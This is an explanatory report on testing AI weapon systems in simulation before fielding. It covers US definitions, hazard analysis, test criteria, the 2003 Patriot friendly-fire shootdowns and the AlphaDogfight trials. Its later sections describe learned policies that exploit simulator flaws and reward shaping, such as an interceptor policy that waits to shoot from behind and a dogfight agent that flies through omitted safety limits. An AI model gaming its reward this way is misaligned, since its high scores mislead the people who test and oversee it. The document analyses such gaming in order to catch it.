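# Simulating Attack and Defence Before Fielding AI Weapon Systems

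## What is simulated, and why before fielding

Simulation before fielding means playing out an AI weapon system's behaviour on computers and in wargames before the system enters operational use. Engineers, testers and officers set the weapon against a simulated opponent and record which objects it fires on, which attacks get past it and how people on both sides respond. They do this to find mistakes while a mistake wastes only computing time. Fielding means making a weapon system available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Under US policy, a prototype in operational use also counts as fielded.

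In an invented example, a system defends an air base with a radar, cameras, small interceptor missiles and software that classifies whatever flies nearby. It may fire on hostile drones, but friendly drones use the same airspace, and civil aircraft come in to land along a corridor a few kilometres from the fence.

### The weapon and the outcome to avoid

The US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The base-defence system meets this definition if a crew switches it on at dusk and it then picks its own targets. It still meets the definition if an operator watches the screen all night, ready to override it. The department calls that an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

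A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It differs from an autonomous system in who chooses the target, so software may still find, track and rank objects, time the shot and steer the missile. For example, an operator who marks four approaching drones has selected a specific group. If the operator instead sets the system to shoot any drone of a certain model, the system is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

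Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous determines whose choice of target testers have to reproduce. For a semi-autonomous weapon, they need a real or modelled operator who can be tired, rushed or overconfident. For an autonomous one, the software that picks the target is the system under test, and they can run it directly.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its troops may fire) and the commander's intent allow. One can happen without a malfunction, for example when software classifies a friendly drone as hostile and fires exactly as its programmers specified. A hostile drone that gets through and hits the fuel store is a mission failure, but not an unintended engagement. The department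 defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rules out doing this by never firing.

These definitions are the US government's. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people often conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems. The definitions above follow the US directive's wording of January 2023, which may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

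A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense asking what safeguards would apply if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. With less time for range trials, the decision to field a system would probably depend more on simulation, so it helps to define the term precisely.

### Software runs, wargames and live tests

People use "simulation" for activities used to answer different questions. In a software run, engineers connect the weapon's own software to a computer model of the world. The model supplies imitation radar tracks and camera images, the software issues commands, and the model calculates what happens next, with no human players involved. Once the model exists, engineers can easily repeat a run thousands of times with small variations. Software runs are therefore well suited to measuring how often, across say 10,000 slightly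 different raids, the software fires on a friendly drone whose identification transmitter has failed.

A wargame is a simulated conflict whose course depends on the decisions of players on opposing sides. Deciding what happens after the players move is called adjudication. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's defence research laboratory, describes wargames ranging from seminar games through manual board games to complex games in which a computer adjudicates the engagements. Militaries use wargames to test a whole planned force, to replay the branch points of a single plan, to work out how to use new equipment, and to compare rival products before buying one.

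A wargame about the air base could examine whether the commander closes the airspace, takes back control of the weapon, or strikes the launch site across a border once attackers start hiding drones among airliners. Rerunning the weapon's software can't show this, because the software doesn't simulate the commander's decisions.

A live test puts real people and equipment on a range. Only a test of the actual hardware can show whether a given radar, in rain and with a jammer switched on, detects a small plastic drone at the distance assumed in the simulation.

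Wargames and software simulations overlap in practice. Goodman and colleagues point to commercial wargames detailed enough to be used for adjudication within a larger game. If programs play both sides, the exercise is much closer to a software simulation than to a wargame.

Test engineers also sort simulations into live, virtual and constructive, according to who operates what. This sorting cuts across the division above. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), live means actual systems in real surroundings, virtual means real people operating simulated systems, and constructive means simulated people operating simulated systems. A crew member at a mock-up console who fights off a computer-generated raid is taking part in a virtual simulation. If a model of a crew member replaces her, the simulation is constructive, even if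 the weapon runs the exact code that will go into the field. The department recommends using that code in simulations where practical.

Constructive simulations can often run faster than real time. For example, one machine would need 69 days to simulate 10,000 ten-minute raids in real time, but about 33 hours at fifty times that speed. However, some decision software works properly only in real time, and the Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that runs at a forced pace may lose realism and value. To finish sooner, testers of such software need more machines rather than faster ones.

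Simulations often mix live, virtual and constructive elements. The air base's radar and launcher could be set up on a range, with a real crew operating them against a real target drone while a computer adds simulated airliners to the radar picture. If the weapon selects one of those airliners, no one is hurt. The department advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

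A simulation can itself be wrong, and militaries have standard terms for checking it. Verification is checking that the model does what its designers specified, for example that a hill hides a drone from the simulated radar if the specification says it should. Validation is checking how well the model represents the real world for its intended use, which in this example means comparing it with a real hill and a real radar. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a stated use. An accreditation for estimating how many interceptors a base needs does not cover estimating how often the weapon fires on civil aircraft. US defence policy requires all of these checks for any model that supports a decision. Engineers also use the first two terms for the weapon, where verification compares it with its specification and validation compares it with the operational need.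 These checks are separate from those on the simulation, so a weapon can do well in a simulation that nobody has properly validated.

### Why attack and defence go together

If a tester sends a fixed list of raids at the base-defence system and counts the results, the count depends on which raids are on the list.

Suppose the designers are choosing between two firing rules, one that lets the system fire on hostile drones anywhere in range and one that lets it fire only on those outside the civil corridor. The attacker, whom wargamers call red, can fly straight at the base or come down the corridor. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell covers 100 single-drone attacks.

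| Firing rule | Red flies straight in | Red uses the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Fire anywhere in range | 95 drones stopped, 0 civil aircraft hit | 90 drones stopped, 4 civil aircraft hit |
| Hold fire in the corridor | 95 drones stopped, 0 civil aircraft hit | 20 drones stopped, 0 civil aircraft hit |

A tester who simulates only the straight attack finds the two rules equally good and both perfectly safe. The four civil aircraft are hit only when red's drones mix with airliners and the tracking software confuses the two. Testers therefore can't determine how often this weapon hits civil aircraft without specifying what red does.

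Red can also change its conduct in response to blue, the side that owns the weapon. If blue adopts the rule of holding fire in the corridor, red can raise its successes from 5 in 100 to 80 in 100 just by changing route, and sooner or later it will notice this. Blue then has a strong reason to drop the rule, which would put the civil aircraft back in danger. An attacker who wanted an international incident might choose the corridor because the four aircraft are there. A tester who simulates the defence against an attacker who never learns will see none of this.

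The same holds for a weapon that attacks. If a drone hunts enemy radars, its hits depend partly on the defenders' decoys, which they will choose after watching the drone at work. The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) alongside coding errors as causes of failure.

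### The argument for simulating first

The case for simulating before fielding rests on four premises: some failures appear only in combat conditions, militaries cannot stage those conditions safely or often, testers can stage them in a simulation, and what testers learn there carries over to the field. If all four are true, a military that skips the simulation leaves those failures for an enemy to discover in combat.

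Some failures clearly appear only in combat, and the table gives one mechanism. Another is emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between components or systems and which nobody specified for any of them. Two base-defence batteries might each work well alone but, when placed side by side, fire their interceptors at the same drone while a different one flies past. A range test with one battery and one target would not reveal this.

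The claim about staging is nearly as firm. No one is going to fly airliners full of passengers through a live-fire exercise, let alone a few hundred times against an attacker who tries something new each time. Putting computer-generated airliners on a real radar screen helps, but that is a form of simulation.

Testers can stage the conditions in a simulation up to a point. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that the assumptions in a simulation may not fully represent real-world complexity and that good data for the models may be scarce. This is more believable than its claim in the same chapter that modelling and simulation offer a solution for "all operational conditions and edge cases", because a simulated battle contains only what its builders put in and the combinations of those parts that a search finds. A simulation without birds, for example, cannot reveal that the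 weapon shoots at geese.

The premise people dispute is that results from simulation carry over to the field. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the field the simulation-to-reality gap. The department attributes this gap to simulated environments that leave out real-world uncertainties and interactions, and it lists overreliance on simulation results among the method's hazards. It holds that simulation works best as a complement to live testing and should not replace it.

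Because a simulated world differs from the real one, simulation is much more reliable for finding faults than for proving that there are none. If the software fires on a friendly drone in one run, engineers can inspect the code or restage the encounter on a range with an unarmed launcher. If the fault turns out to be an artefact of the model, they have lost a few days. But if 10,000 runs produce no wrongful shot, engineers have no particular event to check. To conclude that the weapon is safe, they have to assume that the simulated world resembles the real one in every respect that could have produced such a shot.

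### The order of the work

Testers often have to loop back, but the steps build on one another in this order:

1. List the outcomes that the simulation must be able to reveal.
2. Build the simulated battle.
3. Give the system an opponent that adapts.
4. Search for rare failures, and work out how many runs the search needs.
5. Play wargames with people, and with language models (AI programs that generate text) as players.
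6. Check the simulation against reality.
7. Use the results to decide on fielding.

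## Listing the outcomes the simulation must be able to reveal

A simulation records only the events its builders set it up to record. If nobody logs shots at friendly drones, the results look the same whether the weapon fires on three of them or none. The test team therefore starts by listing what could go wrong as events a program can count.

To make "The system must not endanger civilians" countable, the team has to name an event, say how often it could have happened, and set a limit. At the air base, the event might be a launch at a civil aircraft. It could happen each time a civil aircraft passes within range, and the limit is the number of launches the commander will accept in a given number of passages.

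Counting the friendly aircraft fired on is more useful than counting only those hit, because the decision to fire is wrong even when the missile misses, and a miss may be luck. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). A tester who counted only hits would record one wrongful event instead of two.

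### Kinds of undesired outcome

Several entries on the list come from US policy. The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator for input. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and testing that looks for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The table applies these and other requirements to the air base.

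| Undesired outcome | Example at the air base | What the simulation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Force against friendly troops or civilians | The system fires on an airliner or a friendly drone | Launches at non-hostile aircraft, per encounter |
| Engaging outside the permitted time or area | An interceptor chases a drone over the nearby town | Launches outside the authorised hours, and interceptors that leave the authorised area |
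| Failing to stop when told | The operator orders a halt and another missile leaves five seconds later | Launches after the order |
| Being decoyed or drained of ammunition | Red sends cheap foam gliders ahead of the armed drones | Interceptors spent on decoys, and armed drones that arrive when the launcher is empty |
| Harmful interaction with other automated systems | A neighbouring battery passes on a false track and this one fires at it | Wrongful launches and missed drones with the other system connected, against the same raids without it |
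| Escalation the commander did not want | An interceptor lands across the border and the neighbouring state retaliates | Interceptors that cross the border, and the players' responses in a wargame |
| Failing to defend | A drone hits the fuel store | Hostile drones that reach the base |

Escalation is the hardest of these outcomes to count because it depends on how people interpret an event. For escalation, software runs can count only border crossings.

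### Deriving the list with STPA

A list written from memory includes only the failures its writers happened to think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to find failures. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, which can happen even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method, and the Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems.

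Applying it to the example requires more detail about the set-up. All numbers are illustrative. The base-defence system has 16 interceptors and is allowed to fire between dusk and dawn, up to 5 kilometres from the fence. The civil corridor runs through this area. The software labels each track hostile, friendly or civil, based partly on replies from the aircraft's identification transponder. An operator watches the screen and can order the system to hold fire. A second battery at the far end of the runway exchanges tracks with the first.

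**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable. Here people could die in a civil or friendly aircraft, the base could lose people or equipment, or a border incident could grow into a wider fight. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Losses may depend on things outside the designers' control, such as where an airliner happens to be, but hazards have to be states that designers or operators can prevent. Four hazards cover most of the example:

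- The system directs force at a non-hostile aircraft.
- The system uses force outside the authorised hours or area.
- The system leaves a hostile drone near the base unopposed.
- The system runs out of interceptors while a raid continues.

"The camera fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas caution that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook other causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe", because it does not specify the dangerous condition, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

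The team then inverts each hazard to make a constraint. The first hazard becomes "the system must not direct force at non-hostile aircraft". The team can add another constraint for when that one fails, which gives the testers something else to measure. If an interceptor is already flying towards an airliner, the system must detect this and divert or destroy the interceptor.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom. Commands pass from the commander to the operator, then to the software, then to the launcher, and feedback passes back up. Each controller has a process model, which is the information it currently treats as true, and rules for choosing commands. The software's process model includes the label "hostile" on a track, and the operator's is her mental picture of the sky.

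Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. If the operator's screen shows only the software's label, she can order a halt but has no information to check the label against. It is also a warning sign if two batteries can both claim the same drone.

Testers can use the drawing as an inventory. If it includes an operator but the simulated battle does not, no run will reveal a failure that depends on her. The drawing is not a simulation, and Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow showing a command does not mean anyone will obey it.

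**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

- Nobody gives the command. The software does not launch at an armed drone.
- A controller gives it when it should not. The software launches at a friendly drone.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The software launches before a transponder reply has had time to arrive.
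- The command lasts too long or ends too soon. The operator lifts a hold-fire order while one last airliner is still in the corridor.

Because analysts also examine commands that never come, a weapon that refuses to fire shows up as hazardous from the start.

In the fourth and final step, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer shuts off its thruster while it is still in the air. The legs vibrated as they unfolded and set off a touchdown signal, so the computer's process model has the craft on the ground. At the air base, the software might launch at a friendly drone because the drone's transponder lost power and sent no reply, which led to a "hostile" label. Testers can simulate this scenario directly by flying friendly drones with dead transponders home at dusk, on the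 same heading as the attackers.

This step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other procedures miss. The Department of Defense describes how experts applied it to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and software, and the team made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is a single case, though, and it does not show how many of those issues the same experts would have found with another method in the same time.

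The results also vary with the skill of the analysts, and they are qualitative. The team can use STPA to find that a dead transponder may lead to a wrongful launch, but they need a simulation to estimate how likely that launch is. Someone in authority has to decide what probability the commander should tolerate.

### Criteria for the base-defence system

Suppose the team and the commander settle on these five limits, which are again illustrative:

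1. **Wrongful engagements:** at most 1 launch at a non-hostile aircraft per 10,000 encounters with non-hostile aircraft.
2. **Time and area:** no launch outside the authorised hours, and no interceptor outside the authorised area, in any run.
3. **Stopping:** no launch more than one second after a hold-fire order, in at least 999 of 1,000 orders.
4. **Decoys:** at most 4 of the 16 interceptors spent on decoys in a mixed raid.
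5. **Defence:** at least 90 of every 100 hostile drones stopped, on each route open to the attacker.

The team measures interaction by repeating the runs with the second battery connected and checking the same limits, so the list has no separate entry for it. Checking the time-and-area limit reveals interceptors that cross the border, but wargames have to cover other aspects of escalation.

An encounter here is one pass by a non-hostile aircraft through the system's range while the system is on. A system exactly at the first limit would fire wrongly about once in 500 nights if there were 20 encounters a night, and about once in 50 nights, or seven times a year, if there were 200. The limit may therefore be too loose for a busy airfield, and showing that a system meets it takes far more than 10,000 simulated encounters.

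An average can also hide a high rate of wrongful launches against one kind of aircraft. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 encounters involve airliners with working transponders, and 100 involve friendly drones whose transponders don't work. If the system never fires on an airliner but wrongly fires on one drone, it stays within its overall limit, although it has fired on 1 in 100 of the aircraft most at risk. The team can also improve the average by adding more airliners. It should therefore require the system to meet the first limit separately for each kind of aircraft, including those with silent transponders.

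### Why a single score misleads

Developers often want one number to compare software versions, and the obvious choice is the share of hostile drones stopped. The illustrative table below compares three firing rules over 1,000 hostile drones and 10,000 encounters with non-hostile aircraft.

| Firing rule | Hostile drones stopped | Wrongful launches |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the first sensor's report | 960 | 12 |
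| Wait for a second sensor to agree | 920 | 1 |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 |

If the score counts only drones stopped, the first rule wins and its 12 wrongful launches go uncounted. If the simulation includes no friendly or civil aircraft, the software can't shoot at one by mistake, so even the logs would show no wrongful launches.

If the score counts only wrongful launches, the best rule is never to fire. The department's definition of failure already excludes this rule. It is also unsafe, because drones that get through kill people on the base, so never firing moves the danger from the airliner's passengers to the people the weapon should be protecting.

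A weighted score can combine the two counts by subtracting a penalty for each wrongful launch. The first rule stops 40 more drones than the second but also makes 11 more wrongful launches, so it scores best if the penalty is below about 3.6 drones per launch. Above 920 drones per launch, never firing scores best. Whoever chooses the penalty is deciding, perhaps without noticing, how many drone strikes on the base are as bad as one shot at an airliner.

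Separate limits make that decision explicit. The first rule fails the limit on wrongful engagements, never firing fails the limit on defence, and waiting for the second sensor passes both. The limits don't show which of two passing systems is better, so the team still has to report the counts.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army batteries of Patriot ground-based missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. A score that counted only missiles stopped would have been close to perfect despite the three deaths.

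The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that, as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

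The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
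- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the US investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A simulation that counted only broken rules would therefore not have recorded the shootdown as a failure.

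On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot. According to the official findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The batteries and the command centre grew more confident from one another's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This is an example of the harmful interaction listed in the table of outcomes, with people in the feedback loop.

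The British board found that the crews' training focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributed the gaps in training to 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had weakened. The Defense Science Board added that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements.

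Earlier tests had revealed part of the problem. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that Patriot misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Developers did not fully fix this, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but no one tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the identification system's poor performance had been evident in many training exercises.

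The limit on wrongful engagements would probably have exposed the Tornado failure if testers had applied it separately to friendly aircraft with silent transponders. They would have needed to simulate such aircraft flying down the landing route, past a battery with the wartime criteria and a crew trained in the usual way. The crew's timing would have mattered, because the British board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Testers would have to settle this first, because a simulated crew with a minute might have time to check with headquarters.

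An average over all flights would have hidden the fault. Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is about 0.5 per 10,000, which is within the limit set for the air base. Flights are not the same as encounters, since one aircraft might pass several batteries or none. By contrast, Hawley divides the same two shootings by the 11 engagements that US Patriot units carried out and gets 18 per cent.

For the F/A-18, the equivalent test would have needed at least two connected batteries and a command centre. It is less certain that the test would have reproduced the first mistake, because the public summary did not explain why the jet looked like a missile.

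Exposing a fault does little good if nobody has to act on it. According to Hawley, testers and developers tended to dismiss human-performance problems as training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. If a limit had been agreed beforehand, the known misclassifications would at least have counted as a failed test. After the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems, but simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. These results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

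## Building the simulated battle

The test team needs a simulation in which the outcomes on its list can happen, so that it can count them. For the air base, the simulation includes the sky, the sensors, the launcher and the crew. These parts have to exchange the same kinds of messages as the real equipment, because the weapon's software acts only on the messages it receives.

### One simulated engagement

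| Part | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Positions of all aircraft | Whether hills, rain or darkness block a sensor's view |
| Sensor models | True positions, and what blocks the view | Radar detections with errors, camera images, transponder replies |
| Decision software | Sensor data and the operator's orders | Labels for each track, launch commands |
| Operator, real or modelled | Labels on a screen | Hold-fire orders |
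| Platform model (the launcher) | Launch commands and hold-fire orders | Its direction, and the number of interceptors left |
| Weapon model (the interceptor) | Launch point and target track | Its flight path, and whether it hits |
| Clock | Notice that each part has finished its step | The signal to start the next step |

In the following engagement, a friendly drone with a failed transponder flies home at 40 metres per second. The simulation clock advances in steps of a twentieth of a second. All numbers are illustrative.

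1. At 0 seconds the drone is 5,200 metres from the fence. The environment model finds no hill in the way. The radar model takes the drone's true position, adds an error of up to 30 metres and sends a detection in the real radar's message format.
2. By 3 seconds the decision software has joined several detections into a track and sent an identification query. The transponder model returns nothing.
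3. At 5 seconds the drone crosses the 5-kilometre limit. The software labels it hostile and commands a launch.
4. At 7 seconds the launcher model has finished turning, and an interceptor leaves.
5. At 11 seconds the operator, who has remembered that a friendly drone is due, orders the system to hold fire. This stops further launches but does not recall the interceptor.
6. At 24 seconds the weapon model calculates a hit.

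A separate program records a launch at a non-hostile aircraft at 7 seconds, whatever the interceptor does afterwards. It needs the drone's true identity, which is part of what engineers call ground truth. The decision software must never receive ground truth. If a programmer connects it to the true positions, by mistake or to save time, the software works with perfect tracks and the simulation no longer produces the errors that lead to wrongful launches.

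Testers also choose where the simulated data enters the software. If they supply camera images, the software has to find and classify the drone itself. Supplying finished tracks takes less work because nobody has to simulate camera images, but it skips the image classifier, so testers won't discover if it confuses two models of drone.

### The real decision software or a stand-in

Testers can run the weapon's actual code or replace it with a simpler model of its behaviour. For the air base, this model might be a table giving a 3 in 100 chance that the software labels a silent friendly drone as hostile. The team can write the table before the software exists, and it runs very fast. It is good enough for estimating how many interceptors the base uses on a busy night, but it can't show how often the software mislabels friendly drones, because the simulation only reproduces the rate the team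 entered.

The Department of Defense calls such stand-ins cognitive models. Its guidebook gives them a role early on, when engineers work out what the software should do and how well it could perform in theory. Once the code exists, the argument for using the code itself is that it contains faults nobody knows about and so could not put in a table.

The code also has to run with the settings it will have in the field. A simulation of Patriot with narrower criteria than it used in 2003, for example, would probably not have reproduced the shot at the Tornado.

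The obstacle to simulating a system with its real code is often legal. A developer may regard the code and interface descriptions as its property, and the Department of Defense cautions that the government may have to negotiate access in the contract. A team that learns this after signing may have to use a stand-in.

### How much detail to simulate

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of the world that matter for the question asked. To count interceptors, the team can model each drone as a moving dot. To count launches at friendly drones that are not transmitting, the team must also simulate transponder failures, radar errors and a camera's view in poor light.

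The Department of Defense advises testers to identify the key questions, start with simplified models and refine them step by step. One way to decide whether a part needs refining is to vary it. The team could run the same raids with radar errors of 10 metres and of 50 metres. If the software makes 3 wrongful launches per 10,000 encounters both times, a better model of the radar error would not change the result. If the rate rises from 3 to 40, the team should measure the real radar's error.

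Extra detail slows the simulation, especially with complicated terrain or many aircraft. It also requires more data. For example, a detailed model of a radar in rain needs measurements of that radar in rain, and without them the added detail is guesswork.

The best argument for high fidelity is that software trained on examples, such as an image classifier, may react to a shadow or reflection that no engineer would have listed as important, so nobody can say in advance which details are safe to leave out. A sensible compromise is to run thousands of raids with simple models, then replay the suspicious ones and a random sample of the others in a detailed simulation. The random sample is needed because a fault may not appear in the simple models.

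### Fast clock or real time

Running a simulation faster than real time can create failures that would not occur in the field. Suppose the decision software needs 40 milliseconds to process each radar sweep. On the real base a sweep arrives every second, so the software keeps up. At fifty times normal speed a sweep arrives every 20 milliseconds. The software falls behind and drops detections, and the testers record missed drones that the real weapon would have tracked.

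Engineers can make the simulation clock wait until the software has answered, but this can hide a real failure. If the software sometimes takes three seconds to choose among many targets, the simulated drones stay still during that time, while real ones would have flown another 120 metres.

The Department of Defense lists bench testing as a separate kind of trial for checking whether decisions arrive in time. The air base's team could run the software in real time on the computer that will go into the field, measure the delays, and add them to the fast runs. Any run with a human operator has to be in real time anyway, because she couldn't keep up with her screen at fifty times normal speed.

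### Who owns the simulation

Using the developer's own simulation saves money and time. The engineers who wrote the decision software have probably already connected it to a simulated radar and know how both work. But the developer wants the product to pass, so the Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulations.

If the software learned its behaviour in a simulator, testers have another reason to use a different one, because testing in the same simulator repeats every error from training. For example, if simulated drones always explode when an interceptor comes close, but real ones sometimes fly on, training and testing will share that mistake and their scores will agree despite it.

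An independent simulation is expensive to build and still depends on the developer for descriptions of the interfaces. The developer's version is fine for daily debugging, but an independent one seems worth the extra cost to the government when the results will support a fielding decision.

### Simulated threats and live equipment

In an all-simulated run, testers can launch a raid of 60 drones beside a busy airport as often as they like. If they connect simulated threats to live equipment, they can run far fewer tests, but those tests include real delays, vibration and radio interference that nobody has to model. A live aircraft can also fight a computer-generated opponent without risking a collision with it.

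Connecting the range to the simulation is difficult. If their clocks differ by half a second, an airliner approaching at 70 metres per second appears 35 metres out of place. The Department of Defense also notes that simulation platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine handle rotations differently. As a result, an aircraft that looks right in level flight may tilt the wrong way in a turn.

Testers can also put the decision software on a substitute aircraft before they risk the intended one. The Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics to a small uncrewed aircraft, then to a complex aircraft such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. Each substitute differs from the intended aircraft, so software that works on an F-16 may fail on an aircraft that turns more slowly. Tests that mix live and simulated elements can likewise only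 complement fully live ones, because part of the battle is still a model.

### How simulator errors mislead

The simulation-to-reality gap can arise even with identical decision software if the simulated sensors supply better data than the real ones. For example, the radar model might detect a small plastic drone at 6 kilometres, while the real radar detects it at 3.5 kilometres in rain. If the drone flies at 40 metres per second, the simulated crew has 150 seconds before it arrives and the real crew has 88. An operator who needs two minutes to check a label with headquarters would have time in the simulation but not at the base. The simulation's records would not show this problem, but testers could find it by flying a drone towards the real radar in the rain and comparing the detection distances.

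The gap between simulated and real results can grow when software learns inside the simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually develops a rule, called a policy, for choosing actions that earn more. Training reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong.

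For example, in a hypothetical simulation of the air base, an interceptor destroys a drone if it passes within 5 metres, and the simulator checks the distance between them 20 times a second. The interceptor flies at 250 metres per second and the drone at 50. In a head-on attack, they close by 15 metres between checks. Even on a direct hit, they are within range of each other for only 10 metres of the approach, so the simulator misses one direct hit in three. If the interceptor chases the drone from behind, they close by only 10 metres between checks, and the simulator registers every direct hit.

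A launch policy trained in this simulator will tend to let armed drones fly past and then shoot them from behind. It will get an excellent score, but at the real base the drones would reach the fuel store before they were shot.

Testers can catch such a policy by replaying the engagements and asking why the system waits. They can then repeat the runs with 200 checks a second. At that rate, head-on hits register every time and the advantage of waiting disappears. A result that changes when only the time step changes is an artifact of the simulator.

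Designers can cause similar trouble through the reward itself. In reward shaping, developers use expert knowledge to reward a program for intermediate steps as well as for winning. This speeds up learning, but DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) caution in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that it often encourages behaviour nobody intended.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The main public case of learned combat software moving from a simulator to a real aircraft began with the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held this competition in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote AI programs, or agents, that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one close combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation around an open-source model of how the aircraft flies, and each team supplied only its agent.

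The winning program came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", wore a virtual-reality headset and, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, never fired a shot.

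#### What the simulation supplied and left out

The agents received perfect information about both aircraft, so they didn't have to rely on a radar that could lose its target or search through cloud. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the trials, list this among the unrealistic features of the result. Banger's headset displayed information intended to match the agent's, but he had to read it and react, while the agent received it as numbers.

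The simulation did not have a realistic gun either. An aircraft inflicted damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final. This meant the teams did not have to teach an agent when to fire. It also rewarded very precise aiming, which depends on good data. If one degree is the cone's full angle, an error of about 26 feet in the opponent's reported position would be enough to spoil the aim at maximum range.

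Heron's agent exploited these conditions. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. It recorded 213 kills and 16 losses against other agents.

In training flights, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, and a limit of 135 degrees on the angle of a gun attack rules out head-on shots. The simulation did not include these rules. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the two limits. The agent had exploited this omission, not a programming error, and people noticed because they could compare its flying with rules that pilots already followed.

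Whether the tactic was a fault depends on the purpose. The training limits would not apply in a real fight, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at an enemy. He also thought that years of obeying the rules had left him with habits the agent could exploit. The 5–0 score reflects the agent's flying skill, its perfect information, a gun that made hits easy and the absence of safety rules, but we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

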